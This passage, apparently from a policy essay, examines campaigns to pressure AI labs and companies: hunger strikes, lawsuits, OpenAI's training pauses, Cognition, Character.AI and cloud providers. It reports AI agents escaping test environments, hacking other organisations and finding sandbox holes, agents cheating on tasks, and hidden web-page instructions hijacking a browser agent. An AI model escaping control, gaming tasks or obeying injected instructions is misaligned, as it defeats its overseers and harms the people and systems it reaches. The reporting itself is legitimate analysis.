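Callender asked Anthropic for a great deal, but he said he would end his hunger strike if it met any one of his eight conditions, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Under Johnston's rule, the ask cost then depends only on the condition that is easiest to meet. One condition was a warning that "AI might kill everyone". Anthropic could publish that in an afternoon, and it already tells investors in its prospectus that the harm from an AI catastrophe might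 be more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

Callender was relying on bad publicity. According to Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he thought it would look terrible for Anthropic if he had to go more than 40 days without food, and he said he might target OpenAI next. On 2 December, his tenth day, he was still outside the company's headquarters. Anthropic may fear that even a small concession to one striker would attract others, which is the drawback of looking soft that Baron and Diermeier describe.

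### The lawsuit against five companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs were Irreplaceable's education fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

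They rely on a California law against unfair business practices, which lets a court order a company to stop doing something unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
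- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health or enjoyment of property. Under the unfair-practices law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, an argument that California's courts have accepted from organisations.

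Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with events in July, when hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a supposedly closed environment at OpenAI and hacked another company. The plaintiffs also allege that the labs' agents tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

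A lab that stops because of a boycott loses ground to its rivals, but if the plaintiffs won, a court order would stop all five labs at once. In this respect the suit is more like lobbying for a law than like a corporate campaign. The order wouldn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, so the five labs could still argue that they were losing a race to those companies.

When the first reports appeared, no judge had ruled and none of the companies had offered a concession. Courts rarely use a broad law like this one to shut down an industry's main business, so a complete halt looks unlikely. The plaintiffs could still benefit from a narrower order, or from internal documents if the case gets far enough for them to demand any.

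Two other legal actions against OpenAI ask for less. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. OpenAI responded to Florida that rules should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

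Labs that agree among themselves to slow down also face a legal risk. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Other plaintiffs sued the labs for failing to slow down, and the two suits came within two months of each other. The Brazilian soy traders had trouble with competition law for a similar reason to the labs accused of colluding. Campaigners who ask each lab to promise to stop if the others do should expect the labs' lawyers to object.

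### The pauses that OpenAI chose

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, though no campaigner had got it to agree to do so. In August it announced that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks and that its largest planned runs of one kind were still on hold. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models.

OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it paused in August because its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and because early signs suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to pause development if a model reached this "Critical" level of hacking ability.

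Adopting a safety framework is the easiest of campaigners' demands for a lab to meet, but OpenAI's framework contributed to one of the biggest sacrifices a lab has made. When OpenAI first wrote it in 2023, a model that could reach the critical level was still a theoretical worry, so the promise required almost nothing of the company. By 2026 it required holding back a major product, and OpenAI mostly kept its promise. This is the best argument for getting labs to make conditional promises early. The argument is weaker, though, because a lab can rewrite its promise before the condition is met. Anthropic had done so in February, and OpenAI was rewriting its own framework when it announced the pause.

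The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent that was not supposed to have live internet access found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and, within a week, the rest of its most advanced work.

There was plenty of outside pressure at the time. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) mentions lawmakers and technical experts who wanted the labs to slow down. Florida had asked the judge for its order that month, and OpenAI mentioned the pause in its response. But the timing doesn't show that Florida caused the pause, and a particular security failure explains it well enough. Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", so the pressure didn't come from the White House.

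The evidence that staff played a part is stronger, though still indirect. OpenAI's head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who worked on safety left in the months before the August pause. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siddiqui likewise links Altman's interest in a joint pause, which he raised with employees in September, to resignations and to former researchers' warnings that spread online. Neither account mentions the marches, the hunger strikes or QuitGPT. A protest could have influenced the researchers who resigned, but that is speculation.

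The pauses also show that a lab can tolerate a short stop. The first pause delayed OpenAI's work and led to new safeguards that add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. OpenAI's managers could end each pause when they were satisfied, so they could roughly estimate the delay and expense. That would be harder for the open-ended halt that protesters want.

### Should campaigners press the most careful lab?

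Callender targeted Anthropic, the lab that has talked most about safety, and so did Reichstadter in 2025. Other people who are just as worried about AI think targeting Anthropic is a mistake.

Johnston's warning about praise and punishment applies here, because if campaigners target the lab that publishes its dangers and takes partial steps, its rivals will learn to publish less and do less. The November lawsuit shows how this can happen. Much of its opening quotes the companies' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said last year that there was about a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The plaintiffs could quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta only on "safety concerns", in much milder language. A lawyer who read the complaint would advise other chief executives to speak as mildly as he did.

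This objection is weaker for evidence that labs had to disclose. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before it could sell shares, so a campaigner who quotes its prospectus isn't punishing it for volunteering information. Campaigners who never quoted warnings from people who run labs would also give up some of their most persuasive evidence.

ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign for limits on advanced AI, don't think the safest lab deserves gentler treatment. In 2023 ControlAI campaigned against the labs' "responsible scaling" policies, arguing that they gave companies cover to keep building more powerful systems. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained that people in AI safety divide the labs into good guys and bad guys. On this view, a careful lab that builds an uncontrollable system does as much harm as a careless one, and its good reputation makes the race to build more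 powerful AI look respectable.

Events in 2026 gave them some support. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February Anthropic had rolled back its promise to pause. In August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards described in the report. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but campaigners who had spared the company because of its promise would have been relying on something it no longer offered.

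Campaigners also have a practical reason to press the careful lab, since it may be the most likely to give in. Its employees are more likely to sympathise with them, and it has a reputation for responsibility to lose. In Baron and Diermeier's theory, activists should make their biggest threats against the companies most likely to respond. Callender's plan depends on the company being responsive, because one that didn't mind someone starving outside its door would have no reason to react.

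I think the answer depends on what a campaign demands, since the two sides mostly want different things. A campaign for better testing or more openness needs the leading lab as an example for the others, so attacking it is a mistake. A campaign for a halt has no leader to protect, because no lab has halted. But even then it makes sense to press several labs at once, as the July marchers and the November plaintiffs did. A lone hunger striker can't do that, so Trazzi's demand that a lab stop if the others do was a sensible substitute.

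### Which lab is ahead?

Before campaigners can spare the leader or press the laggard, they need to know which lab is which. The answer changes with the measure.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies mainly on their policies and practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got a D or D−. No company scored above a D on preparing for the most extreme dangers.

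A tracker from the security startup Gray Swan records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of any model tracked, at 62.8%. A company's average can therefore mislead campaigners, and if they want Google to fix something, they should name the model.

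| Measure | Ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and practices (AI Safety Index, December 2025) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Meta, xAI, three Chinese companies |
| Cheating on tasks (Gray Swan, December 2026) | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.7 |
| Terms demanded of the Pentagon (February 2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Pausing training over safety (August 2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic, which said it had no need to |

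OpenAI is first or joint first on three of these measures and behind on the fourth. But its agents hacked Hugging Face, and it paused partly because it had more to fix. A company can move from behind to ahead within months, as OpenAI did between its February contract and its August pause, so campaigners who targeted it for lagging in the spring might have needed a new target by autumn.

The exception is xAI, which is near the bottom on both published policies and cheating. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. A campaign against a laggard would therefore have a strong case against xAI on either measure. The company has also made a small concession before, over its overdue safety framework. But a company that is easy to criticise can still be hard to hurt, and campaigners have had to look for leverage over Grok elsewhere, for example through Apple's App Store.

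### When the lab fights back

Labs can also make campaigning more expensive. In 2025 OpenAI used its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk to subpoena information from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Most had opposed its plan to become a more conventional company.

One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was the Midas Project. Johnston said that OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, a small group that was lobbying for California's SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home. OpenAI asked for his private messages with state legislators and with former OpenAI employees.

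OpenAI said that several critics had appeared soon after Musk sued, and that it wanted to find out whether he was funding them. That is a fair question to ask about an opponent in court, and Musk had once donated to one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute. But Johnston and Calvin both said they had received no money from him, and it's hard to see why finding out required a list of the journalists they had talked to.

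The cost to a small group can be serious even if it wins every legal argument. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the subpoena. Such problems raise R, the cost of the campaign, in the formula for a target's value. The hypothetical campaign for a safety framework was worth $200,000 to the campaigners, so a legal bill of that size would have made it worthless. A lab can easily afford to spend that much, and other groups may drop their plans when they hear about it.

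The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI. They brought the groups a great deal of press coverage, and Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's actions did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He was among the senior people who had left by August 2026. The groups continued their work. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 a few months later, and Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers on the November lawsuit, runs Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which had also received a subpoena.

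## Application-layer companies and their business customers as targets

Tyler Johnston's group, the Midas Project, launched its first big campaign in June 2024, less than two years before it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The target was Cognition, a much smaller start-up that was less than a year old. Its product, Devin, is a coding agent that writes and runs code, browses the web and carries out long tasks with little supervision. As far as outsiders could tell, Cognition had built Devin on other companies' models.

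### The campaign against Cognition

The Midas Project asked Cognition to publish a safety policy based on tests for dangerous abilities, like those of the leading labs. Cognition had said almost nothing in public about how it would prevent misuse, and it hadn't answered the group's emails.

Johnston gave three reasons for targeting Cognition. He thought an agent that runs its own code was a high-risk product. Cognition was far behind on safety, since nearly all the leading AI companies had published a safety policy or at least announced one. And at a valuation of $2 billion, it was too small to ignore a campaign. Johnston expected larger targets to take more resources to beat, so he wanted to gain supporters and a reputation before taking on the labs. Animal-welfare groups had likewise got local restaurants to drop foie gras long before they won over McDonald's.

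Supporters signed a petition, shared posts, and emailed and phoned people the group had selected. Twelve weeks later, on 4 September 2024, Cognition published its first acceptable use policy, which Johnston counted as a response. But the policy sets rules for customers, such as bans on using Devin to write malware or harass people, and lets Cognition suspend anyone who breaks them. It doesn't commit Cognition to testing Devin. Software companies commonly publish such policies, so the campaign may not deserve credit for this one.

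When Johnston asked donors for more money later that year, the Midas Project admitted to a "weak track record" from its first campaign. He thought companies take a threat to their reputation seriously only once a campaign reaches a critical mass, and his was far below it. The group had spent less than $25,000 on all its projects since the summer, and its online activism platform had about 60 users. Under Johnston's own rule, the campaign cost was close to zero, and so was the cost of publishing some rules for customers. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded campaign could get from a company like Cognition.

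The group also had trouble looking legitimate. One reader of the announcement couldn't tell from its website who ran or funded it, and pointed out that it could have been a competitor of Cognition. Johnston replied that he had signed the post himself, that nonprofits have to disclose their finances, and that campaign groups often protect their staff's privacy because the work makes powerful enemies. His answer was reasonable, but a company that wants to dismiss its critics will ask the same question, as OpenAI later did with its subpoenas.

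### Was Cognition the wrong kind of company?

Another reader objected that Cognition was a "wrapper", a company that builds software around someone else's model and perhaps adjusts the model a little. The reader argued that much of the danger from AI that deceives its developers comes from models that labs use internally for AI research, which pressing Cognition would not affect. The reader also expected wrapper companies to be bought or to fade away, because labs would want to make their own coding agents, and was unsure whether speeding up work on the software around models was good or bad for safety.

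Johnston largely agreed that the labs mattered more. He defended starting with Cognition because, he argued, the Midas Project might win against it but couldn't yet win against a lab.

The prediction about wrapper companies has turned out half right. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of the parent company of Cursor, Cognition's best-known rival, in August 2026, according to Everything-PR (2026). Cognition has stayed independent and grown much larger. Turing Post reports that investors valued it at $10.2 billion in 2025 and $26 billion in May 2026, and that by August it was in early talks at a valuation of $40 billion or more. The description "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this" was accurate for a year or two at most.

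Cognition also began to train models. It takes a finished model that another developer has released openly and trains it further, whereas a frontier lab trains from scratch. Most of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that Cognition made this way from Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On Cognition's own coding test, Kimi K3 scored 44.2% and SWE-2 scored 50.0%, so most of the ability came from the original developer.

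Hacking ability shows a different pattern. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that Cognition's SWE-2.1 scored 80.0% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, up from 36.1% for SWE-2. Both models started from Kimi K3, so the gain came from Cognition's own training. Two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored higher, at 91% and 100%. Still, the wrapper objection doesn't account for an application company improving a dangerous ability this much.

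SWE-2.1 also tried to escape its test environment, because Cognition had given it a standing test of whether it could. An alarm tells researchers when it succeeds. Engineers had already searched the environment for holes, but the model found new ones four times during training, and researchers responded each time.

By late 2026, Cognition was doing some of what the campaign had wanted. It tested a model for a dangerous ability, published the scores and added safeguards that block the most harmful kinds of hacking. Three weeks earlier, it had kept the weights of a smaller model from the public because attackers could use the same skills as defenders, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026). It plans to share those weights with trusted companies and researchers.

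There is no sign that the Midas Project caused any of this. Cognition was selling security products by then, and it cited a surge in cyberattacks. It also made these decisions for particular models and could decide differently next time. A safety framework would commit it in advance, so the original request fits the company better now than it did in 2024.

California may end up making that demand by law. SB 53 requires a framework from developers that use more than a set amount of computing power and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Further training of an existing model counts towards the computing total. Cognition's sales were running at $492 million a year in May 2026 and at nearly twice that by August. It is legally unclear whether the computing power used to train Kimi K3 counts towards Cognition's total.

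### What an application company can change

Most application companies still rely on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, excluding those that only write code, and found that almost all ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The company that sells the agent decides what the model may access, who may use it and whether anyone monitors its use.

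| What could go wrong | What the application company can do | What only the model's developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files or spends money by mistake | Limit its permissions and require a person's approval | Make the model more reliable |
| A web page contains hidden instructions that hijack the agent | Filter what it reads and isolate it from sensitive accounts | Train the model to resist |
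| A customer uses the product for hacking | Screen customers, monitor use and close accounts | Train the model to refuse |
| A child becomes dependent on a chatbot | Check ages, limit time or remove the feature | Change how the model talks to everyone |
| A lab uses a dangerous new model internally | Nothing | Put safeguards on internal use |
| A lab trains a model it can't control | Nothing, except take its business elsewhere | Stop |

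Companies make these choices differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet, an AI web browser, works on its own once a user gives it a task. Security researchers showed in 2025 that attackers could give Comet commands through text hidden in a web page. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, requires approval for its agents' actions by default, but customers can switch that off. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent in 4 of the 30 products. In 12, they found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when customers reached their limit.

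These make good campaign demands because outsiders can check many of them by opening an account, and because the lab can't meet them on its customers' behalf. Staufer and colleagues point out that dangerous behaviour comes from an agent's tools, memory and instructions as well as its model, so a lab's own tests don't cover the finished product. For 25 of the 30 agents, the seller had published no internal safety results.

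An application company can also control access to a powerful model. Anthropic requires organisations to apply before they can use Claude Mythos, its strongest model for hacking and biology. But Cognition's *Devin Security* (2026) offers Mythos security scans to businesses that don't have their own access to the model. So Cognition decides in practice which of its customers benefit from those abilities, and campaigners could fairly ask how it vets those customers.

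Application companies come closest to influencing a lab when they choose which models to offer. Cognition added Kimi K3 to Devin soon after the model appeared, and customers can now pick it instead of Claude or GPT. But a lab can also cut off a customer's access. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its models from Windsurf, a coding company, with less than a week's notice, amid rumours that OpenAI was about to buy it. Cognition bought Windsurf the next month.

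A company's choice of model does not affect how labs use models internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often not put safeguards on the models they use internally. Cognition, Perplexity and HubSpot could adopt every measure in the middle column of the table without changing this.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

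The biggest concession by an application company so far concerned teenagers' use of chatbots, not AI escaping control. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also promised to check ages more carefully.

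Character.AI could do this without a new model or permission from a supplier or anyone else. It could also estimate the loss, because its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said minors were fewer than 10% of its users. In Johnston's terms, the ask cost was bounded.

The campaign cost came from several directions at once, and the order of events helps to separate them:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
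| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of the app's characters |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's case go ahead |
| September 2025 | Parents' groups publish tests of the app, more families sue, the Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and parents testify in the Senate |
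| 13 October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors throughout the United States |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |

The lawsuits came first and won smaller changes. Character.AI added a message directing users to a suicide-prevention line, built a separate model for teenagers, and began sending parents reports on how long their children spent in the app. Teenagers could still chat with its bots for a year after Garcia sued. But the court's decision in May 2025 meant that the company faced a trial and might have to open its records, so the cases were getting more expensive. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders and was also a defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases.

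Regulators and lawmakers probably determined the timing. The Federal Trade Commission's questions and the two bills came within seven weeks of the announcement. Character.AI gave news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but a company being sued has good reason not to say that the plaintiffs changed its mind. If Congress was about to ban the product for minors, withdrawing it early would also cost the company less and look better.

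Researchers for two parents' groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours chatting on Character.AI through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful exchanges, including sexual ones with characters posing as adults. Heat Initiative later joined the November 2026 suit against the labs. The research was the closest thing in the case to a corporate campaign, and it came less than two months before the concession. But its effect can't be fully separated from those of the lawsuits and the threat of a law. The lawsuits gave the groups more facts to use, and some of the parents who testified in the Senate were plaintiffs whose stories gave senators a reason to act. Character.AI might have gone on adding warnings if it hadn't faced the threat of a law.

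The Federal Trade Commission had also questioned Meta, OpenAI and four other companies, but none of them went as far as Character.AI that autumn. Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. Character.AI was the most exposed because companion chat was its main business and parents were suing it over their children's deaths. AI safety campaigners rarely have anything comparable, since few harms are as tangible as a child's death. The danger that a coding agent might one day help build a weapon, for example, has no victims who could sue.

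### Can business customers do what the universities did?

Cognition's customers are mostly companies, and one reader of the Midas Project's announcement doubted that campaigns could work on a firm that doesn't sell to the public. Johnston replied that caterers had been vulnerable to the cage-free campaigns because of their institutional customers. He also counted 586 animal-welfare commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, some of which sell nothing under their own names. The reader conceded the point.

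Applied to AI, the method would mean persuading businesses to buy only from suppliers that take certain safety measures. Cognition's website links to accounts of its work with Mercedes-Benz, the weapons maker Anduril and the Brazilian bank Nubank. Mercedes-Benz has far more to lose from bad publicity than Cognition does, and could email Cognition to ask for a safety policy. No campaign seems to have tried this with the business customers of Cognition or any lab. QuitGPT, the largest boycott so far, recruited individual users.

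How much a campaign could achieve by targeting business customers depends on which lab it wants to influence. OpenAI said in late 2024 that about three-quarters of its revenue came from consumer subscriptions. Anthropic depends much more on business customers, who numbered more than 300,000 and provided about 80% of its revenue in 2025. Most of them are tiny, but two, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to press estimates in August 2025.

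Two customers of that size would have had real power over a lab. But SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, now owns Cursor, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Either might press Anthropic on price, but probably not on safety. The other customers are thousands of smaller companies that would have to act together, as the universities did against Russell Athletic.

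Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank brings a lab $20 million a year in profit. The bank asks the lab to let an outside evaluator publish its test results, which would cost the lab $1 million. The lab should agree if it sees more than a 5% chance that the bank will leave if it refuses. Persuading the lab to hold back a model for three months, at the $300 million cost assumed earlier, would take 15 such banks that were certain to leave, or 30 if the lab thought each had an even chance of leaving.

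So the threat has to be believable, which depends on how easily customers can switch. A 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that only 11% of businesses building on AI models had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one, though they may have stayed because they were satisfied. Another 2025 survey, by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37% of large companies were using five or more models. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 9 of the 30 agents let the customer choose among different developers' models, but HubSpot's supported only OpenAI's. A bank using one of those nine could leave a lab by changing a setting, but leaving would be much harder for a bank whose own software was tuned to a single model.

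Easy switching can be bad for safety, because a company that leaves Claude over some failing at Anthropic may replace it with a cheaper, openly released Chinese model. Staufer and colleagues found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese companies, though others may have rules they don't publish. Campaigners should therefore ask buyers to state what would make them stay with their current supplier and which suppliers they would refuse to move to.

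Universities could again be the easiest buyers to organise. California State University, which has more than 460,000 students, agreed in early 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT, or about 0.04% of what OpenAI hoped to earn in 2026. But labs sell to universities partly to win future customers, so the contract may be worth more to OpenAI than its price. Students could press the university's president directly, as the anti-sweatshop students did.

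### Terms that buyers have already set

Businesses have changed what AI companies do when the businesses themselves were at risk. In 2023 Samsung, JPMorgan and Apple restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT, fearing it would leak confidential information. That August OpenAI launched a version for businesses and promised not to train its models on their data. Italian regulators had also objected to OpenAI's handling of data, so customers weren't the only cause.

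Security audits show the same thing on a larger scale. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 25 came with a recognised compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, but 23 had no information about outside safety testing. Corporate buyers routinely ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report and hardly ever ask whether an agent has been tested for dangerous abilities, which probably explains much of the gap. This suggests that vendors would pay for safety tests if enough buyers wanted them.

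Governments are the buyers most willing to write terms into AI contracts, but those terms don't always improve safety. In December 2025, the Trump administration told federal agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and politically neutral. In the best-known case of a customer leaving a lab over safety terms, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because it wanted fewer of them. Several governments have banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from official devices, mainly over data security.

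The closest thing to a campaign aimed at a lab's institutional customer was the effort to keep Grok out of federal agencies. A coalition led by Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to do this in August 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler. It asked again in early 2026, after people used Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. By then the Pentagon was bringing Grok onto its own networks. The coalition had a strong case against a lab that lagged on safety, but it was asking an administration that had no wish to embarrass the supplier, so the failure doesn't show how a bank or a university would respond.

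Retailers can set conditions too. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG reported that a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model had told testers where to find matches and knives and talked about sex. OpenAI cut off the bear's maker, FoloToy. According to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* feed, Amazon now requires approval before anyone can sell an AI toy on its site, and has removed most of the unapproved chatbot toys aimed at children. Whether US PIRG's work led to Amazon's rule is unclear.

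All these buyers were protecting their data, their politics or their customers' children. No company is publicly known to have stopped using a lab's products because the lab weakened its safety framework. A bank has little reason of its own to care whether a lab uses an untested model internally, just as a university had little reason to care about a factory in Honduras until students and workers campaigned over it.

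A modest first demand would be a contract clause requiring the lab to tell the customer whenever it changes its safety framework, and to let the customer leave without penalty if the change weakens the framework. The lab would risk little by agreeing, since SB 53 already makes the largest developers publish such changes. Public universities and state governments would be good first targets, because in most American states anyone can request a copy of their contracts and check for the clause.

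## Cloud providers and app stores as targets

A customer such as a bank can stop buying from a lab, but a cloud provider can shut off the computers a lab runs on, and an app store can keep its chatbot off people's phones. Campaigners have got such companies to act against a customer at least twice. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit, and in January 2026 Apple threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, from its App Store over sexual images of real people. Both companies did less than campaigners had asked, and neither owned a stake in the customer.

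### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2024 Microsoft employees circulated a petition called No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud business, according to Common Dreams. Their campaign wanted Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military. In February 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the military's use of Microsoft's AI had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*.

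Microsoft (2025) answered in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli ministry did on other companies' clouds. In July, 60 investors asked for a review of how Microsoft checks for misuse. Their shares were worth $80 million, or about 0.002% of the company.

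Then, on 6 August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets published an investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure and aimed to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the army plan air strikes. Microsoft said it hadn't known about the surveillance.

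Nine days later Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Current and former employees and local activists set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters, paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes and occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired four employees after the occupation.

On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had switched off some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. The company's standard terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so it didn't need a new policy. The Guardian, quoted by the Real News Network, described the move as the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war.

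Microsoft still sold the ministry software, cloud and AI services, including translation, and went on protecting Israel from cyberattacks. In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter with the same findings in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* and promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts. HG (2026) reports in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft ‘sham’ investigation* that No Azure for Apartheid called this a "sham" and accused Microsoft of cutting only "a single service to a single unit".

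The surveillance probably continued too. The Guardian found, in reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation, before Microsoft cut off any services, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The campaigners allege that Microsoft helped move them to its data centre in Israel. In either case, the campaign changed Microsoft's conduct more than the treatment of Palestinians.

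### Who deserves the credit

KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) quotes Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom police arrested at two of the protests, as saying the cut proves "that direct action works". The order of events only partly supports this. Employees had protested for 15 months without getting Microsoft to withdraw anything, and the company acted 50 days after the investigation appeared. It had started its review before the camp and the sit-in, so neither can have caused the review.

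In his message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian and explained that its sources had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. He didn't thank the protesters, but Microsoft had good reason not to say whether the protest worked, since protesters had just occupied its president's office.

Microsoft also had legal reasons to act. The data was in Europe, and Israeli officials had worried in 2022 that European human-rights laws could force a cloud company to restrict its services. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites Israeli press reports that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli branch had been open with headquarters about this. The branch's head left in May 2026.

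The staff campaign probably still mattered. The Nation (2025) notes that earlier press reports on Microsoft's work for the Israeli military hadn't had the same result, and argues that a revolt by highly paid engineers made the difference this time. Campaign members may also have leaked the documents, though nobody has said publicly whether any of the sources belonged to the campaign. Most likely, the documents showed a breach that Microsoft couldn't deny, and angry employees made it hard for the company to investigate slowly. The campaign would have had a much weaker case without the leak.

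### Contracts that rule out a boycott

Google and Amazon are the closest thing to a comparison group for Microsoft. Both sell cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, and both have faced staff protests. Google fired about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, notes that neither company has done anything like what Microsoft did. Google gave no substantive answer to the group's questions, and Amazon didn't acknowledge them.

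Israel had prepared for such campaigns. Leaked finance ministry documents show that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service, according to The Wire's account of the investigation. When the companies won the contract in 2021, a finance ministry lawyer told reporters that its terms wouldn't let them shut off services in response to a boycott. Microsoft had no such contract, and the Israeli ministry was a customer on standard terms.

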